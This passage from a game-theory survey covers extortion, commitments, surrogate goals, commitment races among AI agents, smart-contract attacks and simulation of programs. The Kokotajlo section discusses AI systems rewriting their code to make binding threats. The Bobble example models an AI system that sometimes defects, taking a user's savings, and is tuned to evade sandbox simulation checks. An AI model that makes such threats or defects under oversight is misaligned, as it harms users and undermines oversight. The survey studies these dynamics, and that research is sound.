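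The two sides must not commit to anything else before the sale, since they could otherwise raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also must not learn the price until they have played, because knowing it could change what they expect from each other. If one side is an extortionist, letting it collect half the price just for taking part would give other people a reason to pose as extortionists.

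### When would both sides agree?

Two sides may fail to agree on a change that leaves both better off, because each may worry that the other will bargain harder once failure does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two conditions that might prevent this. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the change. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

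The difference matters when a target expects attackers to accept its surrogate goal. Before adopting the goal, the target might have paid a quarter of the time. Afterwards, expecting failed threats to be harmless, it might decide never to pay any attacker, whether or not that attacker accepts the goal. This policy satisfies participation independence because it treats all attackers alike, but it violates foreknowledge independence. An attacker that ignored the surrogate goal would face a target that pays less often than before, and the target would more often lose 10.

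The two sides may also favour different improvements and fail to agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with renegotiating programs. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a wasteful one, and if the sets overlap, a fixed rule chooses from the overlap. They argue that a program can safely include any outcome that gives the other side no more than that side would have got by conceding completely, because the other side then gains nothing by holding out for it.

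This explains the minimum payoffs given earlier for the running example. The attacker gets 0 if it concedes completely by making no threat, and the target gets −3 if it concedes completely by paying. If neither program includes anything more generous, the sets overlap only at (0, −3). The target could produce that outcome by, for example, giving 3 to a charity the attacker doesn't care about.

The Center on Long-Term Risk raises two doubts about the assumption that others won't punish a player for being willing to renegotiate. An opponent might bargain harder against all agents that are willing to renegotiate, regardless of how they do so. And the published version of DiGiovanni and colleagues' program makes its fallback offer without checking whether the other side has become more aggressive, which leaves it open to exploitation.

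Renegotiation can also encourage threats when it removes only part of the attacker's loss from a failed threat. If it halves that loss in the running example, from 1 to 0.5, the chance of payment the attacker needs falls from one quarter to one seventh. A surrogate goal doesn't have this effect, because the attacker still loses 1 when the target refuses.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the fallback offer conditional, so that an opponent who bargains harder loses it. A program can check how the opponent's program would respond to a program that doesn't renegotiate. But the text of Always-threaten doesn't show whether its author chose it only because a fallback was available.

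A target may be able to avoid this problem by adopting the surrogate goal first and letting its program choose a bargaining policy afterwards. The program then gives as much weight to the harmless act as to the harmful one, so it has no reason to become bolder. If the owner chooses the policy instead, knowing that failed threats will do no harm, the owner has no reason to make it cautious. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

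## What happens when one side commits before the other can read it?

Timing matters for threats as well as for surrogate goals. When the attacker and target submitted their programs simultaneously, some equilibria were peaceful and others involved extortion. If one side instead submits its program first, and the other reads it before choosing its own, the side that goes first gets the result it prefers.

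### The running example in both orders

The table shows what happens after each program that the first side could submit, if the other side then makes its best reply.

| Submitted first | Best reply | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-pay | Threaten-if-it-pays or Always-threaten | 3 | −3 |
| Always-refuse | Never-threaten or Threaten-if-it-pays | 0 | 0 |
| Pay-only-the-committed | Always-threaten | 3 | −3 |
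| Never-threaten | Any target program | 0 | 0 |
| Threaten-if-it-pays | Always-refuse or Pay-only-the-committed | 0 | 0 |
| Always-threaten | Always-pay or Pay-only-the-committed | 3 | −3 |

A target that goes first should submit Always-refuse, since the attacker collects 3 if the target submits either of its other two programs. An attacker that goes first should submit Always-threaten, since its other two programs earn nothing. Either side gains 3 by going first instead of second.

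Pay-only-the-committed, the target's best choice when both sides submitted at once, does no better than Always-pay if the target goes first.

If the attacker goes first, the target can read Always-threaten perfectly and still lose 3. Reading the code tells the target that the threat is real, so paying is now cheaper than refusing. This saves it 7 if it would otherwise have called the threat a bluff. But the attacker has already made its choice, and nothing the target does now can change it. (An updateless target would refuse anyway, for the reasons given earlier.)

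A target that commits first can refuse threats and still accept other deals. In *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, a blog post about commitments on blockchains, two politicians, Alice and Boris, each control a doomsday computer. Boris plans to program his to blow up the world unless Alice gives him her sandwich. At breakfast, Alice tells him that her computer can read his programs and will hold on to the sandwich if he tries this. Boris gives up the plan. Alice's commitment applies only to threats, so she could still trade him the sandwich for something else. Her computer reads his program after she has committed, but only to check for a threat, which it would refuse.

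Committing first helps only if the other side finds out in time. The blog post takes its doomsday machine from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will respond automatically to an attack, but nobody on the other side knows about it. If each side commits without knowing the other's commitment, the two can clash, as Always-threaten and Always-refuse do.

### The best commitment in a fixed order

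Harrenstein and colleagues study players who commit one after another in a known order. A player's commitment can depend on the actions of those who commit later, so the first to commit is the last to act. The last to commit simply picks an action.

To find an extortion in the technical sense, we work backwards. The last player picks the action that is best for it, given everyone else's commitments. The player before it picks the commitment that is best for it, given how the last player will respond, and so on back to the first.

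In one example, a player called Row chooses a row of the table and a player called Col chooses a column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left is better for Col whatever Row does, so Row expects left and plays top, and both get 2. Col can't improve on this by committing to one column. If it commits to left, Row still plays top, and if it commits to right, Row plays bottom and Col gets 1. Col can get at most 2.5 by committing to choose at random.

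Col does better with a conditional commitment to play right if Row plays top and left if Row plays bottom. Row now gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it plays bottom and Col gets 3. This is also extortion in the ordinary sense, because carrying out the threat would leave Col with 0 when it could have had 2, and the threat leaves Row with 1 instead of 2.

Harrenstein and colleagues give a general method for two players. The player who commits first picks the outcome it likes best and promises to play its part in it. It threatens to answer any other action by the second player with the reply that would hurt that player most. If the second player would still rather do something else, the first player tries its next-best outcome.

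We can apply this to the simultaneous game underlying the running example, in which the attacker leaves the target alone or harms it, and the target keeps its money or pays. The attacker's favourite outcome is (3, −3). It can get this by committing to leave the target alone if it pays and harm it if it doesn't. The target prefers −3 to −10, so it pays. The target's favourite outcome is (0, 0), which it can get by committing to keep its money whatever the attacker does. The attacker then gets −1 from harming the target and 0 from leaving it alone, so it leaves the target alone. These are the same results as in the table of programs.

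They also prove that in a two-player game with conditional commitments, committing first is never worse than committing second. Suppose Bob commits first, Ann commits second, and they reach some outcome. For every action Bob could take, Ann must have a reply that leaves him no better off than he is in that outcome, because otherwise he would have committed to that action and done better. If Ann goes first instead, she can promise her part of the same outcome and threaten those replies if Bob does anything else, so she can get at least as much as before.

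The theorem doesn't hold for commitments to a single action. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to announce "rock" in advance will lose, but a player who can commit to "paper if you play rock, scissors if you play paper, rock if you play scissors" will always win.

Harrenstein and colleagues also show that every game has an optimal sequence of conditional commitments, with an outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse. In the running example, the attacker carries out no threat, whichever side commits first. A known order determines who pays, but it also prevents the damage that occurs when each side commits without seeing the other's commitment.

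### Punishing someone for making a threat

Harrenstein and colleagues describe a three-player game in which one player can stop a second from threatening the third only if it can respond to other players' commitments. Row chooses top or bottom, Col chooses left or right, and a third player, Mat, chooses A or B. Mat commits first, then Col, then Row.

| Row plays | Col plays | Mat plays | Row gets | Col gets | Mat gets |
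|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left or right | A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Top | Left | B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Top | Right | B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | A or B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom | Right | A or B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Mat gets 2 only if Row plays bottom. If Mat answers top with B, Row plays top and gets 4. So Mat has to make top less attractive by answering it with A, which leaves Row with 1. But Col gets 4 if Row plays top and Mat plays A, so Col now has a reason to threaten Row. Col commits to playing right if Row plays bottom. Row would then get 0 from bottom and 1 from top, so Row plays top and Mat gets nothing.

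Mat can't prevent this with a commitment that depends only on what the others do. A threat that works is never carried out, so it may not be visible in anyone's actions. Mat gets at most 1 with any such commitment.

Mat's commitment can also depend on Col's. Mat commits to playing B if Col has threatened to answer bottom with right and Row plays top. Otherwise, Mat commits to playing A. If Col makes the threat, Row plays top and gets 4, while Col gets at most 1. If Col doesn't make the threat, Row would get 1 from top and 3 from bottom, so it plays bottom, and Col gets 3 and Mat gets 2. Col is better off without the threat, so it doesn't make it.

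This is a formal case of deterring a threat by punishing the commitment to make it, but Row still does worse than if nobody could commit. Without commitments, Mat would play B and Col would play left, since neither choice ever does worse than the alternative. Row would then play top and get 4. With Mat's commitment, Row gets only 3. Mat stops Col from threatening Row but makes its own threat against Row, much as a racketeer might keep rival gangs away from the shops that pay him.

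Another of their games shows that committing early can hurt when there are three players. Row and Mat always get the same payoff. If Row plays top, Col plays left and Mat plays B, they get 2 each and Col gets 1. If Row plays bottom and Col plays right, they get 1 each and Col gets 2, whatever Mat plays. They get nothing in any other case.

If Mat commits first, Col second and Row last, Col commits to playing right. Row can then do no better than play bottom, so Row and Mat get 1 each. If Row goes first and Mat last, Row commits to playing top whatever Col does. Col then gets 0 from right and 1 from left, so it plays left, and Row and Mat get 2 each. Mat does better by letting Row go first because Row has an effective threat against Col and Mat doesn't. Being able to respond to commitments doesn't change this. Similarly, a target's allies may do best to let whichever of them has the most power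 over the attacker commit first.

### Contracts that read other contracts

Smart contracts could allow commitments of this kind. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) represent a game as a tree of possible moves. A player's contract cuts off some of that player's later moves. The players deploy their contracts in order, and the first contract's cuts can depend on which contract the next player deploys.

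They argue that being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one and be no worse off than with no contract. This is consistent with Mat's case because Mat's gain would come from letting Row deploy first, not from having no contract.

Landis and Schwartzbach build on this model in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players deploy contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied a dominant firm that commits before its competitor. The running example is not resilient, because the payoffs are (0, 0) without commitments but (3, −3) if the attacker deploys the first contract.

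This attack needs a threat the attacker can carry out and an outcome it prefers to the original one. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Both do the same job, but only one is resilient to the attack.

In the vulnerable escrow contract, the buyer and seller of a digital item both leave deposits. The seller sends the right item or a wrong one, and the buyer accepts it or disputes it. The contract settles a dispute by checking the item against a digital fingerprint that the seller published earlier. A buyer who disputes a correct delivery loses their deposit.

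The seller can exploit this by committing to send the right item only if the buyer has deployed a contract that will dispute it. A buyer who complies gets the item but loses the deposit, while one who refuses gets the deposit back but no item. Complying is better if the item is worth more to the buyer than the price and deposit combined. The seller earns nothing extra from the false dispute, so the proof assumes a slightly malicious seller who prefers to hurt the buyer when doing so costs the seller nothing.

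The attack works only if the buyer can deploy contracts too. The seller has to send the item before the buyer accepts or disputes it, so the seller can respond only to the buyer's contract, not to what the buyer later does. The ability to commit would protect a buyer who committed first, but here it lets the seller demand a commitment from the buyer.

The resilient contract uses a fallible arbitrator, and both sides put money at risk in a dispute. A false dispute might cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to provoke one. The threat also becomes too weak to make the buyer comply. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this contract is resilient whichever side commits first. Checking whether a game is resilient is computationally intractable in general, but they give an efficient method for two players who can see each other's moves.

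They also consider whether a third party can defeat a threat by making a commitment of its own. In their example, an attacker can give the final choice either to the target or to a third player, here called the target's ally. If the target has the final choice, it picks the outcome that it and the ally both like best. But the attacker likes another of the target's options best, so it commits to giving the ally the final choice unless the target commits to that option. The ally, acting in its own interest, would pick the outcome worst for the target, so the target gives in.

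If the ally commits before the attacker, it can promise to choose something else if the attacker makes this threat. The alternative is worse for the ally, but the target prefers it to giving in. The threat would then fail, so the attacker doesn't make it. If the ally commits last, the target has already committed itself, and the ally would only hurt itself by choosing the alternative. The target foresees this and gives in. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that giving another player the last commitment never makes a vulnerable game resilient.

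According to *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, these attacks are not yet practical on the Ethereum blockchain. Users can't make their transaction fees depend on the state of a contract, and one contract can't easily inspect another. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for predicting a contract's behaviour from its code. But an attacker can avoid that problem by demanding that the target deploy a particular contract and checking its digital fingerprint, which doesn't require understanding any code the target wrote. Truce and Tribute used the same text comparison, but here the side that commits first chooses the text both must use.

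### A victim that extorts back

A commitment can also expose the attacker. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Hubáček and Yeo, Financial Cryptography 2026) studies a system in which two players leave deposits and each reports whether the other behaved as agreed. A bad report destroys the other player's deposit. Either player can therefore demand money and threaten to file a bad report if the other doesn't pay.

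Without a binding commitment, this threat fails because the attacker could take the payment and destroy the deposit anyway. The running example rules this out by assumption. Here, the attacker can solve the problem by locking up more money than it demands in a second contract that returns the money only if the attacker keeps its word. The victim can then trust that paying will save the deposit.

But the attacker can't recover the locked money until the victim responds to the demand, so the victim can make a counter-demand backed by locked money of its own, and the attacker can answer with another. Each round ties up more money. Hubáček and Yeo show that if the attacker has no more funds than the victim, the victim wins this contest and gets its deposit back without paying anything. They conclude that their system is safe from such extortion if it only recommends outcomes that pay both players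 equally, assuming the players bring only the money they need for their deposits.

An attacker with more money can start with a demand too large for the victim to counter. If the attacker has 12 units and the victim has 10, and both can only use whole units, the attacker can demand 5 and the victim has to pay.

A victim with equal funds can win by going second, apparently because the attacker's contract doesn't specify how it will respond to a counter-demand. Harrenstein and colleagues, by contrast, assume that a commitment settles what a player will do in every foreseeable circumstance. An attacker that also bound itself never to pay a counter-demand would presumably regain the advantage of going first.

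The law may offer the victim better protection. A threat made through a smart contract leaves a public record, which the victim can take to court if it knows who the attacker is. If the court returns the deposit and fines the attacker, the attacker can't profitably demand more than the victim's legal fees, because the victim would sue instead of paying. The contract's code alone may not prove the case. Hubáček and Yeo note that an extortion contract can look like an ordinary financial instrument, so the court has to establish what the attacker intended.

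### The race to commit first

Harrenstein and colleagues assume that circumstances determine the order in which players commit. When the players can influence the order, each has a reason to go first. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. Such an agent has reason to commit before its potential victims do and before anyone who might threaten it.

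Whether an agent commits first or second depends on how much it knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. If a target works out that an attacker will be Always-threaten and then decides to pay, the target has gone second, even if nobody has written the attacker's program yet. An agent can therefore weaken its own position by thinking about its opponent too soon.

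But an agent that commits early knows less about what it should commit to. Suppose an attacker doesn't know how much harm it can do. There is a three-quarters chance that the target would lose 10, as in the running example, and a one-quarter chance that it would lose only 2, in which case it would refuse to pay 3. If the attacker commits straight away, it has a three-quarters chance of gaining 3 and otherwise loses 1, for an average gain of 2. If it investigates first and threatens only a target that would pay, it averages 2.25.

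The attacker gains a little more by investigating first, but this gives the target time to commit to refusing. If the chance of that is above one in nine, the attacker does better by committing immediately. It will then sometimes carry out a threat that it would never have made if it had known more.

The target faces a similar choice. It can commit to Always-refuse straight away, but then it also refuses the bank. Writing a program that can distinguish the bank from an extortionist takes longer, and an attacker may commit in the meantime.

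Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a pot or let it grow. Both do better if they wait, but each has a reason to take the larger share just before the other does. Similarly, agents in a commitment race would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing sooner.

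One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit first acts on them before they have had time to become wise. Even agents that are generally wiser than people might make mistakes nobody has anticipated.

Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo thinks this gives limited reassurance about advanced AI systems. People can't usually bind themselves to lifelong revenge just by deciding to, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. AI systems may also find it easier to make their threats believable, and some may have less to lose from retaliation or a bad reputation.

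Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an agent foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other arguments that it must act before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

Other critics think that only badly designed agents would get into such races, and find it suspicious that the agent that has thought least should win. A responder that rejects unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable gives nobody a reason to rush, because an early demand earns no more than a fair one. But the responder has to choose this rule and a standard of fairness before its opponent influences either. An opponent could commit to punishing anyone whose standard differs from its own. The responder would then have a reason to change its standard, just as its own rule gives the opponent a reason to change its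 demands.

An agent might avoid some mistakes by studying bargaining in general and waiting until it has found a good policy before thinking about what particular opponents might commit to. The similar proposal in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* depends on both sides being able to think clearly about what to commit to.

Another suggestion is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Each side announces its commitment and can withdraw it after seeing the other's. In the running example, the attacker might announce Always-threaten while the target announces Always-refuse. Both can see that this would lead to (−1, −10), and either can prevent it by withdrawing. But each would rather the other withdrew, so they may start a new race to be the first to give up the ability to withdraw.

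Agents could also follow the policy they would have chosen before knowing which side they would be on. In the running example, someone with an equal chance of being the attacker or the target would expect −5.5 if a threat were carried out, and would want to rule that out. But peace and successful extortion both average 0, since the payment only moves 3 from one side to the other. This person would have no reason to prefer peace, and would favour extortion if the attacker valued the money more than the target did.

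## What happens when only one side can read, or reads with errors?

So far, both sides have read each other's programs without mistakes. If one side can't read, the outcome can reverse, and the side that can still read doesn't always benefit. To see why, we return to players who submit their programs simultaneously.

### Only the attacker reads

A target that can't read the attacker's program can't use Pay-only-the-committed, so it has to choose between Always-pay and Always-refuse. Each cell gives the attacker's payoff first, and bold marks the equilibria.

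| | Always-pay | Always-refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Never-threaten | 0, 0 | **0, 0** |
| Threaten-if-it-pays | 3, −3 | **0, 0** |
| Always-threaten | **3, −3** | −1, −10 |

Pay-only-the-committed weakly dominated Always-refuse when the target could read, but no policy does when it can't, because Always-pay loses 3 against Threaten-if-it-pays and Always-refuse loses nothing. If the target thinks the attacker is Always-threaten with probability d and otherwise Threaten-if-it-pays, refusing loses 10d on average and paying loses 3, so refusing is better if d is below 30 per cent.

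The attacker also has less reason to commit, because the target can no longer respond to the commitment. Always-threaten earns the same as Threaten-if-it-pays against a payer and 1 less against a refuser. Repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated programs therefore removes Always-threaten and then Always-pay, which leaves payoffs of (0, 0). With reading on both sides, the same procedure led to (3, −3). Extortion remains an equilibrium, but only if the attacker is certain the target will pay.

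A refuser that receives a threat can infer that it faces Always-threaten, because an accurate Threaten-if-it-pays would not have threatened it. Paying would then save the refuser 7. But a program that pays whenever it is threatened is Always-pay, which Threaten-if-it-pays exploits.

A target that can't read code can't punish an attacker for adopting a threatening program, the way Mat punished Col in the three-player game. It can respond only once the threat arrives. It also can't use the attacker's code to tell an extortionist from a bank.

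### Only the target reads

An attacker that cannot read its targets' code has to choose between Never-threaten and Always-threaten. It can't tell which targets would refuse, so a target's policy of refusing doesn't deter it. It threatens everyone if it estimates that more than a quarter of targets pay. A refuser among many payers therefore receives as many threats as they do and loses 10 each time.

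The target's ability to read doesn't solve this. As when both sides could read, eliminating dominated programs leads to (3, −3).

Reading does help the target against bluffs. Suppose an attacker can also submit a program that threatens everyone but walks away if the target refuses. A target that reads this program refuses and loses nothing. But the same ability makes a real commitment more valuable to the attacker, which can now prove that it isn't bluffing. If we add the bluffing program to the game, eliminating dominated programs gives these results:

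| Who can read | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | −3 |
| Only the target | 3 | −3 |
| Only the attacker | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The target does worse whenever it can read the attacker's code. Schelling similarly argued that a threat has to reach its victim to work, so someone who cannot receive messages may be safer than someone who can. Here the target receives the threat either way, but if it can't read the code, it has no proof that the attacker is bound to carry out the threat.

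This protects the target only if the attacker knows that the target can't read. An attacker that wrongly believes the target can read may submit Always-threaten against a target that refuses, for payoffs of (−1, −10).

Choosing not to read doesn't give a target the same protection as being unable to read, because whoever chooses the attacker's program does so at the same time and can't see the target's choice.

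### Paying to simulate the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies one-sided reading in which one player can pay a fixed fee to simulate the other. A player who pays learns exactly what the other will do and chooses the best reply.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and the company split. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect and keeps her money in the bank.

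Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox first, and the system cannot react to being simulated. If it always cooperated, she would trust it without paying for the simulation, which would give the company a reason to make it defect. In equilibrium, the system defects 7 per cent of the time, while Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

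The fee determines how often the system defects. Each defection that Alice catches saves her $100,000, so with a 7 per cent defection rate, simulating saves her $7,000 on average, equal to the fee. If the fee fell to $1,000, the defection rate would fall to 1 per cent. Alice would still simulate five times in six, because she has to simulate that often to make defection unprofitable for the company.

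Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players if it takes few enough resources and lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both would gain if the simulated player could commit to an action. The proof excludes games with certain kinds of ties.

In other games, simulation hurts the player who uses it. In the next table, the simulator chooses up or down, the other player chooses left or right, and the simulator's payoff is listed first.

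| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. But if the other player expects to be simulated, it can choose right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Simulation thus lets the other player commit first. When simulation is free, it adds this equilibrium, which is worse for the simulator. If someone pays the simulator to simulate, this equilibrium becomes the only one.

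Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, her partner doesn't try to guess the password, because a wrong guess would send him to jail. If he could easily simulate her, he could predict her password and empty the account. She foresees this and refuses to start the business.

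Threat games usually have two equilibria, one favouring each side. Paying one player to simulate removes the equilibrium that player prefers. Likewise, in the running example, a target that reads ends up paying, and an attacker that reads ends up making no threat. The model assumes that a simulator always gives the best reply to what it learns, which excludes a target that reads Always-threaten and refuses anyway.

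A reading fee also changes whom the attacker threatens. Suppose reading a target costs the attacker 0.3, and a share p of targets would pay. Reading every target brings it 3p − 0.3 on average, while threatening everyone without reading brings it 4p − 1. Reading is the best option if p is between 10 and 70 per cent.

If fewer than 10 per cent of targets would pay, the attacker leaves everyone alone, so the few payers regain the protection they lost when reading was free. If more than 70 per cent would pay, the attacker threatens everyone without reading their code. Refusers then suffer even though their code can be read.

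### When the simulated player can randomise

In that model, the simulator learns the other player's actual action, even if the other player chose it at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that the simulator learns only the probabilities. If a robot chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, simulating it doesn't help its opponent win.

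Randomising removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game. Suppose Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If his robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob keeps her money. Alice would trust a robot that always cooperates, but she would also trust one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Bob can lower the rate to about 83 per cent before she would refuse to lend. At that rate, she gains nothing on average from lending and can't recover even a small simulation fee. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and without simulation she refuses to lend.

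The same problem arises whenever the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding, as the target of a threat does, and never chooses a response when another would be better for both players. In such games, this kind of simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both.

Simulation helps again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can use a more secure arrangement that halves the gains from cooperation but limits her loss to $25,000. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88 per cent, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason to keep the rate at that level. In equilibrium, he usually submits a robot that cooperates at that rate but occasionally submits one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes uses partial trust without simulating. Both gain if the fee is low enough.

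Unpredictable randomness also solves the password problem, because the simulating player then learns only that the password is random. Simulation can also help when players have to coordinate on a project before deciding whether to trust each other. But determining whether it helps in a given game is computationally intractable in general.

### Commitments that the other side sees imperfectly

A commitment may also lose its value if the other side occasionally misreads it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first player's choice eliminates the advantage of going first.

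A small change to the running example shows why. Suppose committing itself costs the attacker 0.1, perhaps in fees, and bluffing is free. The target reads both committed and bluffing attackers correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the target could read perfectly, the attacker would commit, the target would pay, and the attacker would keep 2.9.

If the target is certain that the attacker has committed, then on the rare occasions when it reads a bluff, it will assume it has misread and pay anyway. The attacker can therefore save 0.1 by bluffing. The target can foresee this, so there is no equilibrium in which the attacker always commits and the target always pays.

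The attacker regains its advantage if it chooses randomly between committing and bluffing. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's result depends on excluding such mixed strategies. If the noise is small, the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation.

In our example, the attacker bluffs about 2.3 per cent of the time. The target pays whenever it reads a commitment, and about 97 per cent of the time when it reads a bluff. The occasional bluffs give the target a reason to act on what it reads, which gives the attacker a reason to commit. The attacker still averages about 2.9, so the reading errors hardly protect the target.

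*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the argument to games with more players. Unless there are special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise still approximately holds when the noise is small.

Commitment can lose its value when observing is noisy, and also when observing lowers the observer's payoff. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small loss from observing the first player's action reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe it. A player who is already sure what the other has done won't accept that loss to check, so the other needn't do it. Commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. It can also regain its value if the second player chooses how accurately to observe, as *Sequential Contests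 When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows for contests with a mixed equilibrium.

These results also apply to the target's commitment. If a policy of refusal sometimes makes the target lose an honest bargain, the target has a reason to drop the policy secretly. An attacker that expects this may treat a reading of "refuser" as a mistake. When neither side gives anything up by committing, as in the original running example, neither gains by secretly dropping its commitment, and slight noise doesn't undermine the equilibrium.

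### When most alarms are false

A target that reads with errors may treat harmless programs as threats. Suppose it scans 10,000 programs, of which 1 per cent would threaten it. Its test detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless programs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would threaten | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

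Only 90 of the 585 flagged programs, or about 15 per cent, would threaten the target. If the target struck every flagged program before any made a threat, it would hit 495 harmless ones. At the usual damage of 4 each, these would lose 1,980 in total, and their owners could reasonably regard the target as the attacker.

The target can improve these odds by waiting for a demand. Most harmless programs never make one, so threateners are more common among the programs that do. If half the programs making demands are threateners, about 95 per cent of those the same test flags will be threateners. Testing the original flagged group again would also raise its share of threateners, to about 77 per cent, but only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Running the same analyser twice would mostly repeat the same errors.

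An attacker looking for targets that would pay has the same difficulty. If 1 per cent of targets would pay and its test is equally accurate, only about 15 per cent of the targets it flags would pay. A committed attacker needs a better than 25 per cent chance of being paid, so it leaves all of them alone.

If 2 per cent of targets would pay, about 27 per cent of those flagged would, and threatening them becomes profitable. The attacker then threatens 670 of 10,000 targets, and 490 of them refuse and lose 10 each. A refuser's own policy was enough to deter an attacker that read its code accurately, but when the attacker makes reading errors, the refuser's safety also depends on how many other targets pay.

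Refusing can still be better than paying when an attacker misreads. Suppose Threaten-if-it-pays is equally likely to mistake a refuser for a payer or a payer for a refuser. Always-refuse then loses less than Always-pay if the error rate is below 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

A target may also know that someone has attacked it but not who. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) studies this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In the model, at most one of several attackers gets a chance to attack. The defender then receives an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate against anyone. The defender may miss an attack, see one that didn't happen, or blame the wrong attacker.

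Attackers can hide behind each other. Suppose two attackers are equally likely to be responsible for an attack, and the defender retaliates against anyone it considers at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty. If one of them starts attacking three times as often, the probability that the other is guilty falls from 50 to 25 per cent, below the threshold. The other attacker no longer expects retaliation, so it becomes more aggressive too.

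Russian military intelligence appears to have used this tactic against the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. According to American officials, it disrupted the opening ceremony with a cyberattack that it routed through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a suspect because of earlier attacks. An extortionist could similarly write its program to look like the work of a better-known extortionist.

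Better detection can lead to more attacks. Suppose a defender starts noticing attacks that it used to miss, but can't tell which of two attackers made them. Retaliating against either attacker becomes riskier because the other may be responsible, so both may attack more often.

Better identification can also weaken deterrence. If clear evidence becomes more common after real attacks, its absence makes a suspect look more innocent. The defender may then retaliate less often after ambiguous signals, which can lower the overall chance of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that deterrence improves when both abilities improve together, so that the defender can clearly attribute some attacks it used to miss. Reducing false alarms also strengthens deterrence.

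A defender that can commit to its policy in advance always faces fewer attacks, but it shouldn't necessarily retaliate more after every signal. As attacks become rarer, some kinds of signal are more often false alarms, and the defender may do better to ignore those. In 1998, the US Department of Defense initially blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions into its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers turned out to be two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli.

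The model covers attacks that benefit the attacker directly, not demands for payment. It also assumes that retaliating against the right attacker benefits the defender. In the running example, however, retaliation always lowers the target's payoff by 1, so wrongly accusing someone makes it even harder to make retaliation believable.

### Knowing only part of the program

Reading may also be incomplete without being wrong. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's text. These might, for example, narrow the opponent down to one of several models from the same company. Their measure of transparency runs from 0, when the program receives no information about its opponent's identity, to 1, when it receives the opponent's exact identity.

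The test used eight programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Each program had a level of caution, and cooperated only if it assigned at least that much probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. The signals were based on measures of how similarly two programs behaved or how similar their code was.

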